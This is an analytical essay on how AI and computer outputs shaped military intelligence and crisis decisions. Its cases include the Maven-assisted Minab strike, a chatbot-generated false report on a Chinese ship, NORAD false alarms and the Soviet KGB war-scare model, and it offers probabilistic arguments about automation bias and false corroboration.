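Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported for the news site Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign disagreed with the many critics who blamed AI in the first days after the strike. On their account, the Minab base was a "deliberate" target, meaning one that people select in advance from intelligence and satellite pictures. It had probably been on a list the military had compiled over decades. They said AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. They also said people had missed the changes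 in the imagery, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search could have prevented it. The school appeared in Iranian business listings. This is a good argument that software could have caught the error if someone had set it to check the list against public sources, but it doesn't show that the software actually in use made the error less likely. Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause, although they stressed that the findings were preliminary.

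Bloomberg reached a different conclusion in September after speaking to people involved in the military's internal review, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes.

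Bloomberg also found causes unrelated to software. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts. A former official told the Associated Press that the same cuts had stopped work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and mosques that the military must not strike.

The two accounts agree that the record was wrong before any software used it, but they disagree about what happened next. If Maven passed on an entry that planners would have accepted anyway, Semafor's sources are right to blame people and records. If planners would have checked a list from their own staff more carefully, overreliance on Maven was also a cause. Nobody has published evidence about what they would have done. The Belgrade bombing suggests that planners can be just as trusting when the source is another agency.

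Even if Bloomberg's sources are right, "too much confidence" doesn't explain why the staff were confident. They may have seen Maven as more objective than a colleague. They may also have been short of time, or used to the system being right.

Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* adds a fact that fits neither account well. CNN's sources said critical databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. They said senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes anyway, for what two sources called "expediency". If so, the fault in the data was at least partly visible, and the commanders took a known risk to get targets quickly.

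But a warning that a record is old is much less informative than a note that the building is a school. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 records in the earlier example carry an age warning, including all 20 stale ones. A commander who heeds every warning would hold back 280 good targets to avoid 20 bad ones. That may be the right choice when the bad ones could be schools, but a commander in a hurry could start to ignore the warnings.

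David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes presents this as his own assessment, since the inquiry's findings remain secret. He is very likely right, as Bloomberg didn't report that software ordered the attack either. But the dispute is about how much that person relied on Maven's recommendation, and his statement doesn't settle that.

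Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged. If AI simply copies what the military already does, he said, "it can speed up that type of error". Lewis's explanation seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far. The false assumption at Minab was years old, and Maven may have put it into a strike plan faster than a human staff would have.

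The Pentagon's inquiry might settle some of this, but it had not released the findings by 26 November 2026. The investigating officer submitted a first version to Central Command in April. According to Cohen, as of early July the military had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. One US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from having to examine failures that went back years. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

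### Maven's first years in Somalia

A single strike can't show whether a system makes mistakes more or less common. To try to find out, Airwars compared the two years before the US military introduced Maven's image recognition in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, which Airwars published with the news site The Intercept.

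| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, and the larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. Maven may have contributed to the extra strikes by finding more targets, though commanders could also have ordered more strikes without it.

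The rise from 1 in 7 (about 9 of 64 strikes) to 1 in 5 (about 31 of 153) could easily be due to chance, because the numbers are so small.

A rival explanation is that shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia by declaring it an "area of active hostilities". A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of looser rules from the effect of new software. It would be better to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same period that didn't, but the military keeps that information classified and may not always have it. After strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior US official boasted that AI had helped to identify the targets, yet Central Command later said that it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

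The count may also contain the kind of reporting bias that Weidmann found in Afghanistan. Airwars can record only the deaths that someone reports. If journalists and human rights groups paid more attention to Somalia as the strikes increased, the recorded toll would have risen faster than the real one.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. The figures support this conclusion, which matters because advocates of such systems often promise greater accuracy. But the figures don't show that Maven increased the harm. Maven could have improved accuracy while the looser rules caused enough harm to outweigh the benefit.

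## How a crisis weakens the checks on a machine's report

A faulty report does no harm if somebody catches the fault before anyone acts on it. In an ordinary week, the analyst can go back to the raw material, a colleague can review the draft, a reader can phone and ask where a claim came from, another agency can compare the report with its own information, and someone at a meeting can object. These checks take time, access to the sources or a willingness to risk annoying people, all of which can be scarce in a crisis. In the spring of 2026, most of these checks failed to stop a false report about a Chinese ship.

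### The report on the Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode on CNN on 18 September 2026, citing four anonymous sources. All four said the military had made plans to intercept the ship. According to the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said military planes were already in the air.

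Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. They then called off the operation.

According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst had given the chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports and sent it out.

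One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted. The crew might have submitted to a search, and the Chinese government might have done no more than protest furiously.

CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying and, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), didn't specify its destination either. It's also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The use of classified intercepts suggests a government system, but the analyst could have pasted them into a commercial one. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools aren't necessarily very different from commercial ones. The chatbot may have made something up, misread an ambiguous manifest or accurately summarised a document that was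 wrong.

Two weeks after CNN's report, Keating (2026) pointed out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the report didn't explain how the error came to light. That is the most important missing fact for judging the checks. They worked, though very late, if a standing rule required a second look before any boarding, but the US military was just lucky if the error came to light because one officer happened to be suspicious.

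The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters didn't respond to CNN's questions. On 21 September, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for an investigation in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. They asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine this case and the Minab strike. They also asked whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the senators relied on public reports and gave no further operational details, so their letter doesn't confirm CNN's account.

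Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has said how reliable the chatbot had been on such questions or what the analyst did to check its answer. It is a poor description of the officers who prepared to board. They apparently learned only at the last moment that AI was involved, so they trusted the report because it looked like a colleague's work, not because a machine wrote it.

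People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the US government accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The affair caused lasting resentment in China but no fighting. One difference is that in 1993 the two governments had weeks to argue about an inspection, while in 2026 aircraft had taken off before anyone re-read the intelligence.

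### Little time

How much time leaders have depends on the crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US general who oversaw Project Maven, notes that leaders might have to decide in minutes whether to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, but could deliberate for days or weeks in other situations.

People in a hurry tend to drop the slow checks first. An officer can check in a minute whether a report seems plausible, but finding the analyst, who may be asleep, and going through everything the chatbot received could take hours. So the officer is most likely to keep the check that depends on how the report reads, and language models are very good at producing text that reads well.

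Some of the time pressure comes from the response itself. Suppose a suspicious ship is three days from port and tracing the claim about its cargo would take four hours. That leaves plenty of time. But if a commander sends aircraft up at once, the decision has to be made within the few hours their fuel lasts, and anyone who wants to trace the claim has to ask for a delay to an operation in progress. It isn't clear from CNN's account whether this happened with the Chinese ship. The problem would be easy to avoid, though, since someone could start tracing the claim while the crews were still getting ready.

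### Hidden sources and familiar formats

Intelligence agencies conceal their sources from many of the people who read their reports, because each person who knows about an informant or an intercepted phone line could expose it. The reader may see only a vague description, such as "a source with good access". This can work well if someone at the agency that produced the report knows the source and can answer questions about it.

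If a chatbot has blended a dozen intercepts and web pages into one paragraph, the analyst who asked the question may not know which claim rests on which document. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who "don't even question where they got the data from". She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

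Shanahan worries about the same problem among government leaders. Even if governments keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, it can shape the ordinary intelligence that leaders read, and they may not know it has. In a real crisis, Shanahan writes, "there may be no time to question how AI shaped the intelligence".

A standard format can also hide where a report came from. Intelligence reports have a fixed layout so that busy readers can find what they need, and readers learn to associate that layout with the work that normally goes into one. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

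The layout used to be reasonable evidence. Suppose half the items that reach an officer have been through a proper review. Of those, 99 percent have the standard layout, compared with 5 percent of unreviewed notes, because few people bother to format a rough note. The chance that an item in the standard layout has been through review is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.05) ≈ 95 percent

Now suppose analysts can format any note in seconds, and 90 percent of the unreviewed ones arrive in the standard layout. The chance falls to

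0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52 percent

The officer can now infer almost nothing from the layout, but an officer who learned the job before chatbots may still treat it as a sign of quality. I invented these figures, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on them.

### More reports than reviewers can handle

AI speeds up writing reports more than it speeds up tracing them to their sources. Suppose a desk can trace 40 reports a day and normally receives 35. In a crisis, analysts using chatbots send it 100 a day. The backlog grows by 60 a day, so after five days 300 reports are waiting, more than a week's work. Urgent reports can't wait that long, so the desk would pass some on untraced or spend less time on each.

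A sensible desk would review the most alarming reports first. The Chinese ship report would have been near the top of that list, so overload alone doesn't explain why it got so far. But people also forward alarming reports fastest, and the forwarded copy may arrive before the review is finished.

The best-known account of overloaded reviewers comes from the war in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and one of its sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each. Keating recounts that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Checking 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts had to verify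 targets independently.

The American military also lacks a common procedure for reviewers to follow. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards (The Jerusalem Post, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*). An audit found that the Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). That shortage doesn't explain the false report on the ship, but it leaves fewer people to write and enforce common rules.

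### Fear of blame

An official who receives a doubtful warning can pass it on or hold it back. Let *L* be the blame for holding back a warning that turns out to be true, and *F* the blame for passing on one that turns out to be false. If the official thinks the warning has a probability *p* of being true, passing it on carries less expected blame when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

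p > F / (F + L)

If an official would get 50 times as much blame for holding back a true warning as for passing on a false one, the threshold for passing on a warning is a 1/51, or about 2 percent, chance that it is true. The official can believe that a warning is 95 percent likely to be false and still have good reason to pass it on.

Forwarding a warning one doubts can be reasonable rather than cowardly, because a defence minister would want to hear about a 5 percent chance of an attack. But if four officials in turn forward the warning without mentioning their doubts, the fifth sees a report that four colleagues seem to have endorsed, although each of them thought it was probably wrong.

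A machine's warning may be especially hard to hold back because the system usually keeps a log that an inquiry can read later, while a colleague's worried remark in a corridor leaves no record. This idea plausibly extends Zhong and Xu's explanation that Chinese emergency officials preferred recommendations they could defend, but their experiment didn't test it.

Fear of blame can also make people more careful. An officer who sends armed troops onto a Chinese ship because of a false report will face serious blame, which may be why officials took another look. They might not hesitate in the same way before striking a building that the records list as a military site, as at Minab.

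### Counting one source twice

Comparing reports is normally a good way to catch a mistake, but if the reports share a source, their agreement can make people more confident in the mistake. Treating such reports as independent evidence is called *false corroboration*.

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a foreign ship has hostile intent. A report arrives that is 20 times likelier if the intent is hostile than if it isn't. The odds were 1 to 99, and multiplying by 20 makes them 20 to 99:

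20 / (20 + 99) ≈ 17 percent

Then a second alarming report arrives from another headquarters. If the officer counts it as independent and equally strong, the odds rise by another factor of 20, to 400 to 99:

400 / (400 + 99) ≈ 80 percent

But suppose the second headquarters had just rewritten the first report. It would have sent the same report whatever the ship's intent, so it adds no evidence and the correct probability is still 17 percent. An officer who boards at 50 percent would reach that threshold only by mistaking the copy for independent evidence.

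In practice, the officer may not know whether the second report is a copy. Let *c* be the chance that it is. Suppose that an independent report would be alarming 80 percent of the time if the intent is hostile and 4 percent of the time if it isn't, which gives the same ratio of 20. A copy of the first report is always alarming. The second report should then multiply the odds by

(c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.04(1 − c))

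| Chance that the second report is a copy | Factor for the odds | Probability of hostile intent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 percent |
| 10 percent | 6.0 | 55 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.7 | 26 percent |
| 100 percent | 1 | 17 percent |

Even a 10 percent chance that the second report was copied from the first takes away much of its value. Two independent false alarms would be rare, so when two alarming reports arrive, copying is a fairly likely explanation. A phone call to ask where the second report came from could therefore be more useful than a third report.

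Chatbots create new ways for this to happen. Analysts in two commands might put the same documents into the same model and get the same wrong answer. A chatbot that searches an intelligence database might also find an earlier false report there and use it to support a new one. None of CNN's sources described anything like this in the case of the Chinese ship.

However, the news coverage of the ship shows how easily it could happen. ynet, The Straits Times, Schuler and The Jerusalem Post all carried the story within about a day, and all relied on CNN. A reader who saw all of them would still have only CNN's four anonymous sources. The retelling also introduced a discrepancy about who discovered that AI had generated the report. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst, whereas the CNN passage reproduced by Slashdot credits officials who dug deeper into the report.

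### The NORAD false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. One of the posts was NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and within about six minutes concluded that the alarm was false. Data from a training exercise simulating an attack had got into the live warning system, so the screens looked just as they would have in a real one.

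On 3 June 1980, screens at the headquarters of the US bomber force again showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The totals kept changing and didn't match those at other command posts. NORAD's satellites and radars had again detected nothing. The same fault caused another alarm three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a computer chip worth less than a dollar. NORAD's computer constantly tested the communication lines by sending messages in the same format as attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was turning some of the zeros into twos.

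Independent evidence can bring a probability down as fast as false corroboration can push it up. Suppose the screens had convinced an officer that the odds of a real attack were even. If the satellites and the radars would each miss such an attack only one time in 20, and for unrelated reasons, their silence changes the odds to

1 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400

or a probability of about 0.25 percent. Both checks take only minutes.

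These checks worked because the faults lay between the sensors and the screens, so officers could go back to the sensors. In Petrov's case the satellite's own data was wrong, and checking it again would have shown the same false launches. The equivalent check for the Chinese ship was to go back to the manifest and the intercepts, which officials seem to have done only at the end.

NORAD's staff also had practice with false alarms. A 1980 Senate report counted about 150 in 18 months that were serious enough to need evaluation. People who deal with false alarms every few days know whom to call and don't assume that a frightening warning on a screen is real. An official who receives a false AI-written report for the first time lacks that experience.

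These cases are only partial evidence that checks hold in a crisis. Relations with the Soviet Union were poor in June 1980, after its invasion of Afghanistan, but neither alarm came during a confrontation in which leaders expected war within days, when an attack would have seemed more believable. The officers could also use sensors to check whether an attack was under way, but sensors can't show an official whether troops at a border are bluffing.

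### An AI adviser in the room

Group discussion gives people another chance to catch a mistake, provided someone is willing to speak. Suppose eight officials hear a wrong report, each has a 30 percent chance of doubting it, and each doubter has a 50 percent chance of saying so. If they act independently, the chance that at least one objects is

1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.5)⁸ ≈ 73 percent

If only one doubter in ten is willing to speak, it falls to about 22 percent, although the officials are just as perceptive as before.

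In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, held a workshop on how an AI adviser might affect such a discussion. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe giving technology and regional experts a hypothetical crisis in which China blockaded Taiwan. The experts had an imaginary AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain their likely consequences.

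They immediately wanted to know more about the AI system and why it made its recommendations, and to weigh its advice against that of the human experts at the table before trusting it. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could slow decisions, partly because it produces more material for people to assess and authenticate. The United States might lose the initiative during the delay, but people could also have more time to find a mistake, and an AI that challenged their assumptions might make them less likely to agree too quickly.

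The discussion also raised the opposite danger, that if people thought the system was all-knowing, an analyst might hesitate to challenge it and the group could converge on its answer, especially when time was short. One expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the department that builds the system could gain influence over the others. A State Department official who questioned a Pentagon system might then also be starting a quarrel with the Pentagon.

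The workshop participants discussed an imaginary product, and there was no comparison group that received the same advice from a person. The participants had also come to the workshop to think about AI, so it is unsurprising that they asked how the system worked. Officials in a real crisis would have less time and might have used the system every day for a year without trouble.

The experts in the workshop also knew which advice came from the AI. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently didn't, so they had no reason to ask the questions that the experts asked at once.

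## The Soviet war-warning computer of the early 1980s

In most of the documented cases so far, the people who trusted or doubted a machine were analysts and officers. In the early 1980s, however, a computer's results reportedly went to the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the Soviet Union. Once a month, the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, sent it the results of a model that scored Soviet strength against American strength. KGB officers abroad were meanwhile looking for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, an effort called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

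The main public source on the computer is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The US government released the report in 2015 after a 12-year fight by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, according to the group's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015). Censors blacked out many of the sources, so readers can't tell how many people described the computer or how they knew about it. The board also wrote "reportedly" beside many of the details.

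### How the model scored the two countries

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. Technology was changing quickly, and relations with the United States had become more complicated. The KGB had reportedly told the Politburo that it would be unable to assess the balance between the two countries without such a model.

The model drew on 40,000 pieces of data, each with its own weight. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The program combined all this into one number. It fixed the total military, economic and political power of the United States at 100, so the score was

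score = 100 × Soviet power / American power

The board gives four values:

| Score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The Soviet Union was thus already well below the level the model's designers considered safe. The report also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of its score falling below 40, but censors redacted the claim's source. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores, and the model apparently had no link to military plans. The claim is therefore weak evidence of what Soviet leaders would have done.

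A score like this depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a much simpler model had only two parts, and the Soviet Union rated 100 for nuclear weapons and 30 for its economy. With equal weights, the score would be

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 65

which is in the safe range. If the designers gave the economy 80 percent of the weight, the score would be

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44

which is close to the critical threshold, although nothing about either country has changed.

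The actual weights remain unknown. The KGB reportedly chose factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. Industrial output matters much less in a nuclear war that could end within hours than in a war that lasts for years, so a model built on those factors might have underrated a country with more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons.

The low score may, however, have reflected a real weakness. Simulations that American analysts ran, meant to approximate the Soviet model, suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed to achieve its wartime aims.

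Even a perfect measure of relative strength would not have shown whether the United States meant to attack. The KGB's analysts supplied that step themselves, by assuming that an America with decisive superiority might be tempted to strike first. Starting from a score of 45, an American build-up of one-eighth would have been enough to reach the critical threshold if Soviet power stayed the same:

45 / 1.125 = 40

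The score would have fallen just as far whether the Americans were arming out of fear or to attack. Some evidence also went against the KGB's assumption. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949, and it didn't use them against the Soviet Union.

### Reports from officers who didn't believe them

In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war. He had a special KGB institute draw up a list of things for officers abroad to look for. The institute's staff asked for more time but had to be ready by November. Some officers in the field thought the resulting requirements were badly conceived.

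The London office received its standing instructions by telegram in February 1983. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior officer there, was secretly working for Britain. According to CrimeReads, he smuggled the telegram out of the embassy in his pocket. He and the historian Christopher Andrew later published it in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions*, a collection of KGB documents. Colom Piella accepts these telegrams as genuine in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (2024), a study that draws on East German intelligence files. The minutes of an October 1983 meeting confirm one of the telegrams' main rules, that officers had to report every two weeks.

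The telegram contained questions about evacuation routes, blood reserves, nuclear weapons stores, and people who worked in banks and churches. Later instructions added slaughterhouses and post offices. Officers in the United States had to watch the movement of gold, expensive jewellery and rare paintings.

Some of these ideas were reasonable, since a government planning a nuclear war might well stock up on blood. But hospitals also collect blood in peacetime, and people move gold for all sorts of reasons. An East German document from later in the decade mentions a catalogue of 292 warning signs. If each appeared by coincidence in one month out of twenty, a perfectly ordinary month would produce about 15 of them:

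292 / 20 ≈ 15

Headquarters needed a record of peacetime conditions to know that 15 signs were normal. The two-week rule could have helped provide one, because it required officers to report even when they had found nothing new. But the London office often failed to send these reports, and Moscow had to keep reminding it.

None of the London officers who worked on RYAN's political reporting believed that an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong, and thought their own office's alarmist reports might be partly to blame. The office still kept sending whatever might fit the instructions. In March 1984 it sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The information came from a British newspaper. The same month, a junior officer sent another urgent message after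 listening to a BBC report. Headquarters praised the office's work and singled out a report about a local blood donor campaign as especially interesting.

KGB reports from the field normally didn't name specific sources, so a reader in Moscow might not have known that the urgent cable repeated a newspaper story. The cable's marking made it look more important than it was, much as the standard layout apparently did for the AI-written report on the Chinese ship. The board concluded that the leaders' fears were prompting more reports, which in turn added to those fears.

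The KGB was aware of at least part of the problem. In August 1984 one of its generals, Lev Shapkin, visited East Berlin to discuss RYAN. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records his warning that a large number of Western measures might deceive them. Shapkin wanted to list only signs that were indispensable to a surprise attack. Field officers would receive tasks based on the list but not the list itself, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid "boilerplate language". This was sensible, because officers who didn't know exactly what headquarters was looking for would find it harder to tailor their reports to its expectations.

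### One computer or two

The board treated the field reports and the strength score as parts of a single system. It wrote that even harmless information from newspapers and broadcasts went into the database. If so, the database may have held reports of the London blood drive along with Soviet budget figures.

Colom Piella thinks there were probably two systems. One calculated the balance of strength, and an anonymous official interviewed in 1990 said it was in the defence ministry. The other was a KGB program meant to process the warning signs that officers collected. In his account, Gordievsky confused the two and the Americans repeated the mistake. Colom Piella acknowledges that the East German files don't contain enough detail about the computers to settle the matter.

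The files show that the program for processing warning signs was far from finished. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces 233 pages of them in English translation. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told allied services that the KGB had filled seven folders with possible signs. It had not yet decided how to choose or weight them, or where to process them. Wolf noted that the KGB created a division to lead the work only in July 1984, when it was still planning how to evaluate the information by computer. In 1986 some analysts still thought the system couldn't support decisions.

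This case fits the argument less closely if there were two computers, because the dubious reports from London may then never have influenced the strength score. Leaders could have received both unreliable reports and a questionable score that was not based on them.

If there was only one, the reports could have entered the calculation but might have made little difference, because 400 wrong elements of average weight would make up only 1 percent of the total for 40,000 elements. The designers could have given the warning signs much more weight, but there is no evidence that they did.

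### The Able Archer exercise

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. That year's exercise simulated a step-by-step move from normal readiness to a general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Petrov had faced the false satellite alarm six weeks earlier.

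The Soviet military's reaction was unusually strong. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet units suspended all flights except intelligence missions, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years.

The board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, but it admitted that it was hard to judge how much. American intelligence found no evidence of the large-scale preparations it expected before a major attack on NATO. The board suggested that Soviet forces might have kept their measures limited and secret to avoid provoking the attack they feared. That is possible, but it makes the theory that they were seriously afraid harder to test, because a small reaction would then fit both serious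 fear and mild concern.

Other historians reject the idea that the exercise nearly led to war. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time and that the Soviet Union and its allies watched the exercise calmly. An East German military report from 7 November, which Colom Piella quotes, explained that the simulated escalation was part of the exercise and didn't reflect NATO's view of the international situation.

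The best-known evidence for panic is Gordievsky's claim that Moscow sent an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November, warning that heightened alert at American bases might indicate an imminent attack. But nobody has found this telegram. Still, Colom Piella accepts that the unusual military movements took place and thinks nobody has explained them satisfactorily.

In March 1984 President Reagan asked the American ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders were really afraid or were just making propaganda. The National Security Archive suggests that the answer was "both", which seems the most reasonable reading. Soviet leaders had an interest in making the new American missiles in Europe look dangerous, but some of their military measures were costly and secret, which would be odd if the measures were only for show. Soviet leaders could also have feared American intentions in general without expecting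 an attack that particular week.

Even if the fear was intense, there is little reason to think the computer caused it. The report gives a score for 1984 but none for November 1983. The urgent cables about the newspaper story and the BBC broadcast came four months after the exercise. A monthly comparison of two countries' total strength would have changed very little in five days, and it couldn't have shown whether an exercise was cover for an attack. At most, the scores could have made leaders more inclined to expect the worst.

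### The five premises in this case

The evidence that Soviet leaders saw the computer's output as more precise or less partial is indirect. The board suspected that a scientific-looking model appealed to them because almost all of them had trained as engineers, and because it could turn a confusing strategic balance into a number. Both explanations are plausible, but the board quoted no leader who gave either one. The word "objective" may not have been the Soviets' own. The board wrote that the model would "objectively measure" the balance, and the phrase about "objective" warning signs comes from an archive's modern summary of the East German note. At least one senior Communist Party official, Vadim Zagladin, said that the Kremlin shouldn't rely on computer systems devised by scientists.

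The evidence doesn't show that Soviet leaders gave the model's output too much weight. The board wrote that the extent to which the model drove the Politburo's thinking "is not clear". American intelligence analysts had concluded in 1988 that the results might have contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters, which is a weaker claim and concerns the KGB rather than the Politburo. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to worry, including new American missiles and memories of the German surprise attack in 1941. A group of human advisers had reportedly persuaded Andropov that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind economically and scientifically. Since the model's results were similarly bleak, the leaders' alarm doesn't show whether the model or the advisers influenced them more.

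**The data had faults that the output didn't show. These are documented for the field reports but inferred for the score.** Soviet estimates of American weapons contained errors too. Warsaw Pact sources credited the Pershing II, a missile the United States was about to deploy in West Germany, with a range of 2,500 kilometres, enough to threaten Moscow. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach the city. There is no record of whether the wrong figure went into the computer, but if it did, the output would not have revealed the mistake.

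Documents show that tension weakened the checks on the KGB's reporting, but its similar effect on the leadership is inferred. In 1984 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed an unprecedented telegram telling Soviet ambassadors not to interfere with the work of the intelligence services. An ambassador who knew Britain well could have explained that blood drives were routine. But the tension built up over several years, so this case is only indirect evidence of what happens when leaders have hours to decide. It may also say more about dictatorships, where contradicting the leadership is risky, than about governments in general.

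**The claim that the errors led the Soviet military to act on a wrong estimate is an inference, and the computer's part in it is unsupported.** The military shortened the time its submarines needed to launch missiles and took many other precautions against a surprise attack. If its leaders believed that such an attack was likely, they were wrong about American intentions. But the precautions could also have been prudent planning against an unlikely disaster, and nobody has shown that a score from the computer caused any of them.

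American analysts of the same period offer a rough comparison with human judgment made without such a computer, although they faced a different question, which was whether Soviet leaders were afraid. In two estimates in 1984, they declared that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The board later criticised them for being so certain with so little information about the Soviet leadership, and for explaining away facts that didn't fit. If Miles is right, they were largely correct about Able Archer, but their evidence in 1984 didn't justify their confidence.

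## From a wrong estimate to miscalculation between states

Soviet leaders may have badly misjudged American intentions in 1983, but no war followed. A wrong estimate of an adversary does harm only if it changes what a government does, and that depends on how close the government already was to acting and on how the adversary responds.

### Misperception and miscalculation

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how leaders fit new information to what they already believe. They tend to see a rival's moves as more planned and better coordinated than they are, and they find it hard to imagine that their own side looks threatening. Two governments that only want to be safe can therefore enter what scholars call a spiral, in which they arm against each other and each takes the other's weapons as proof of bad intentions.

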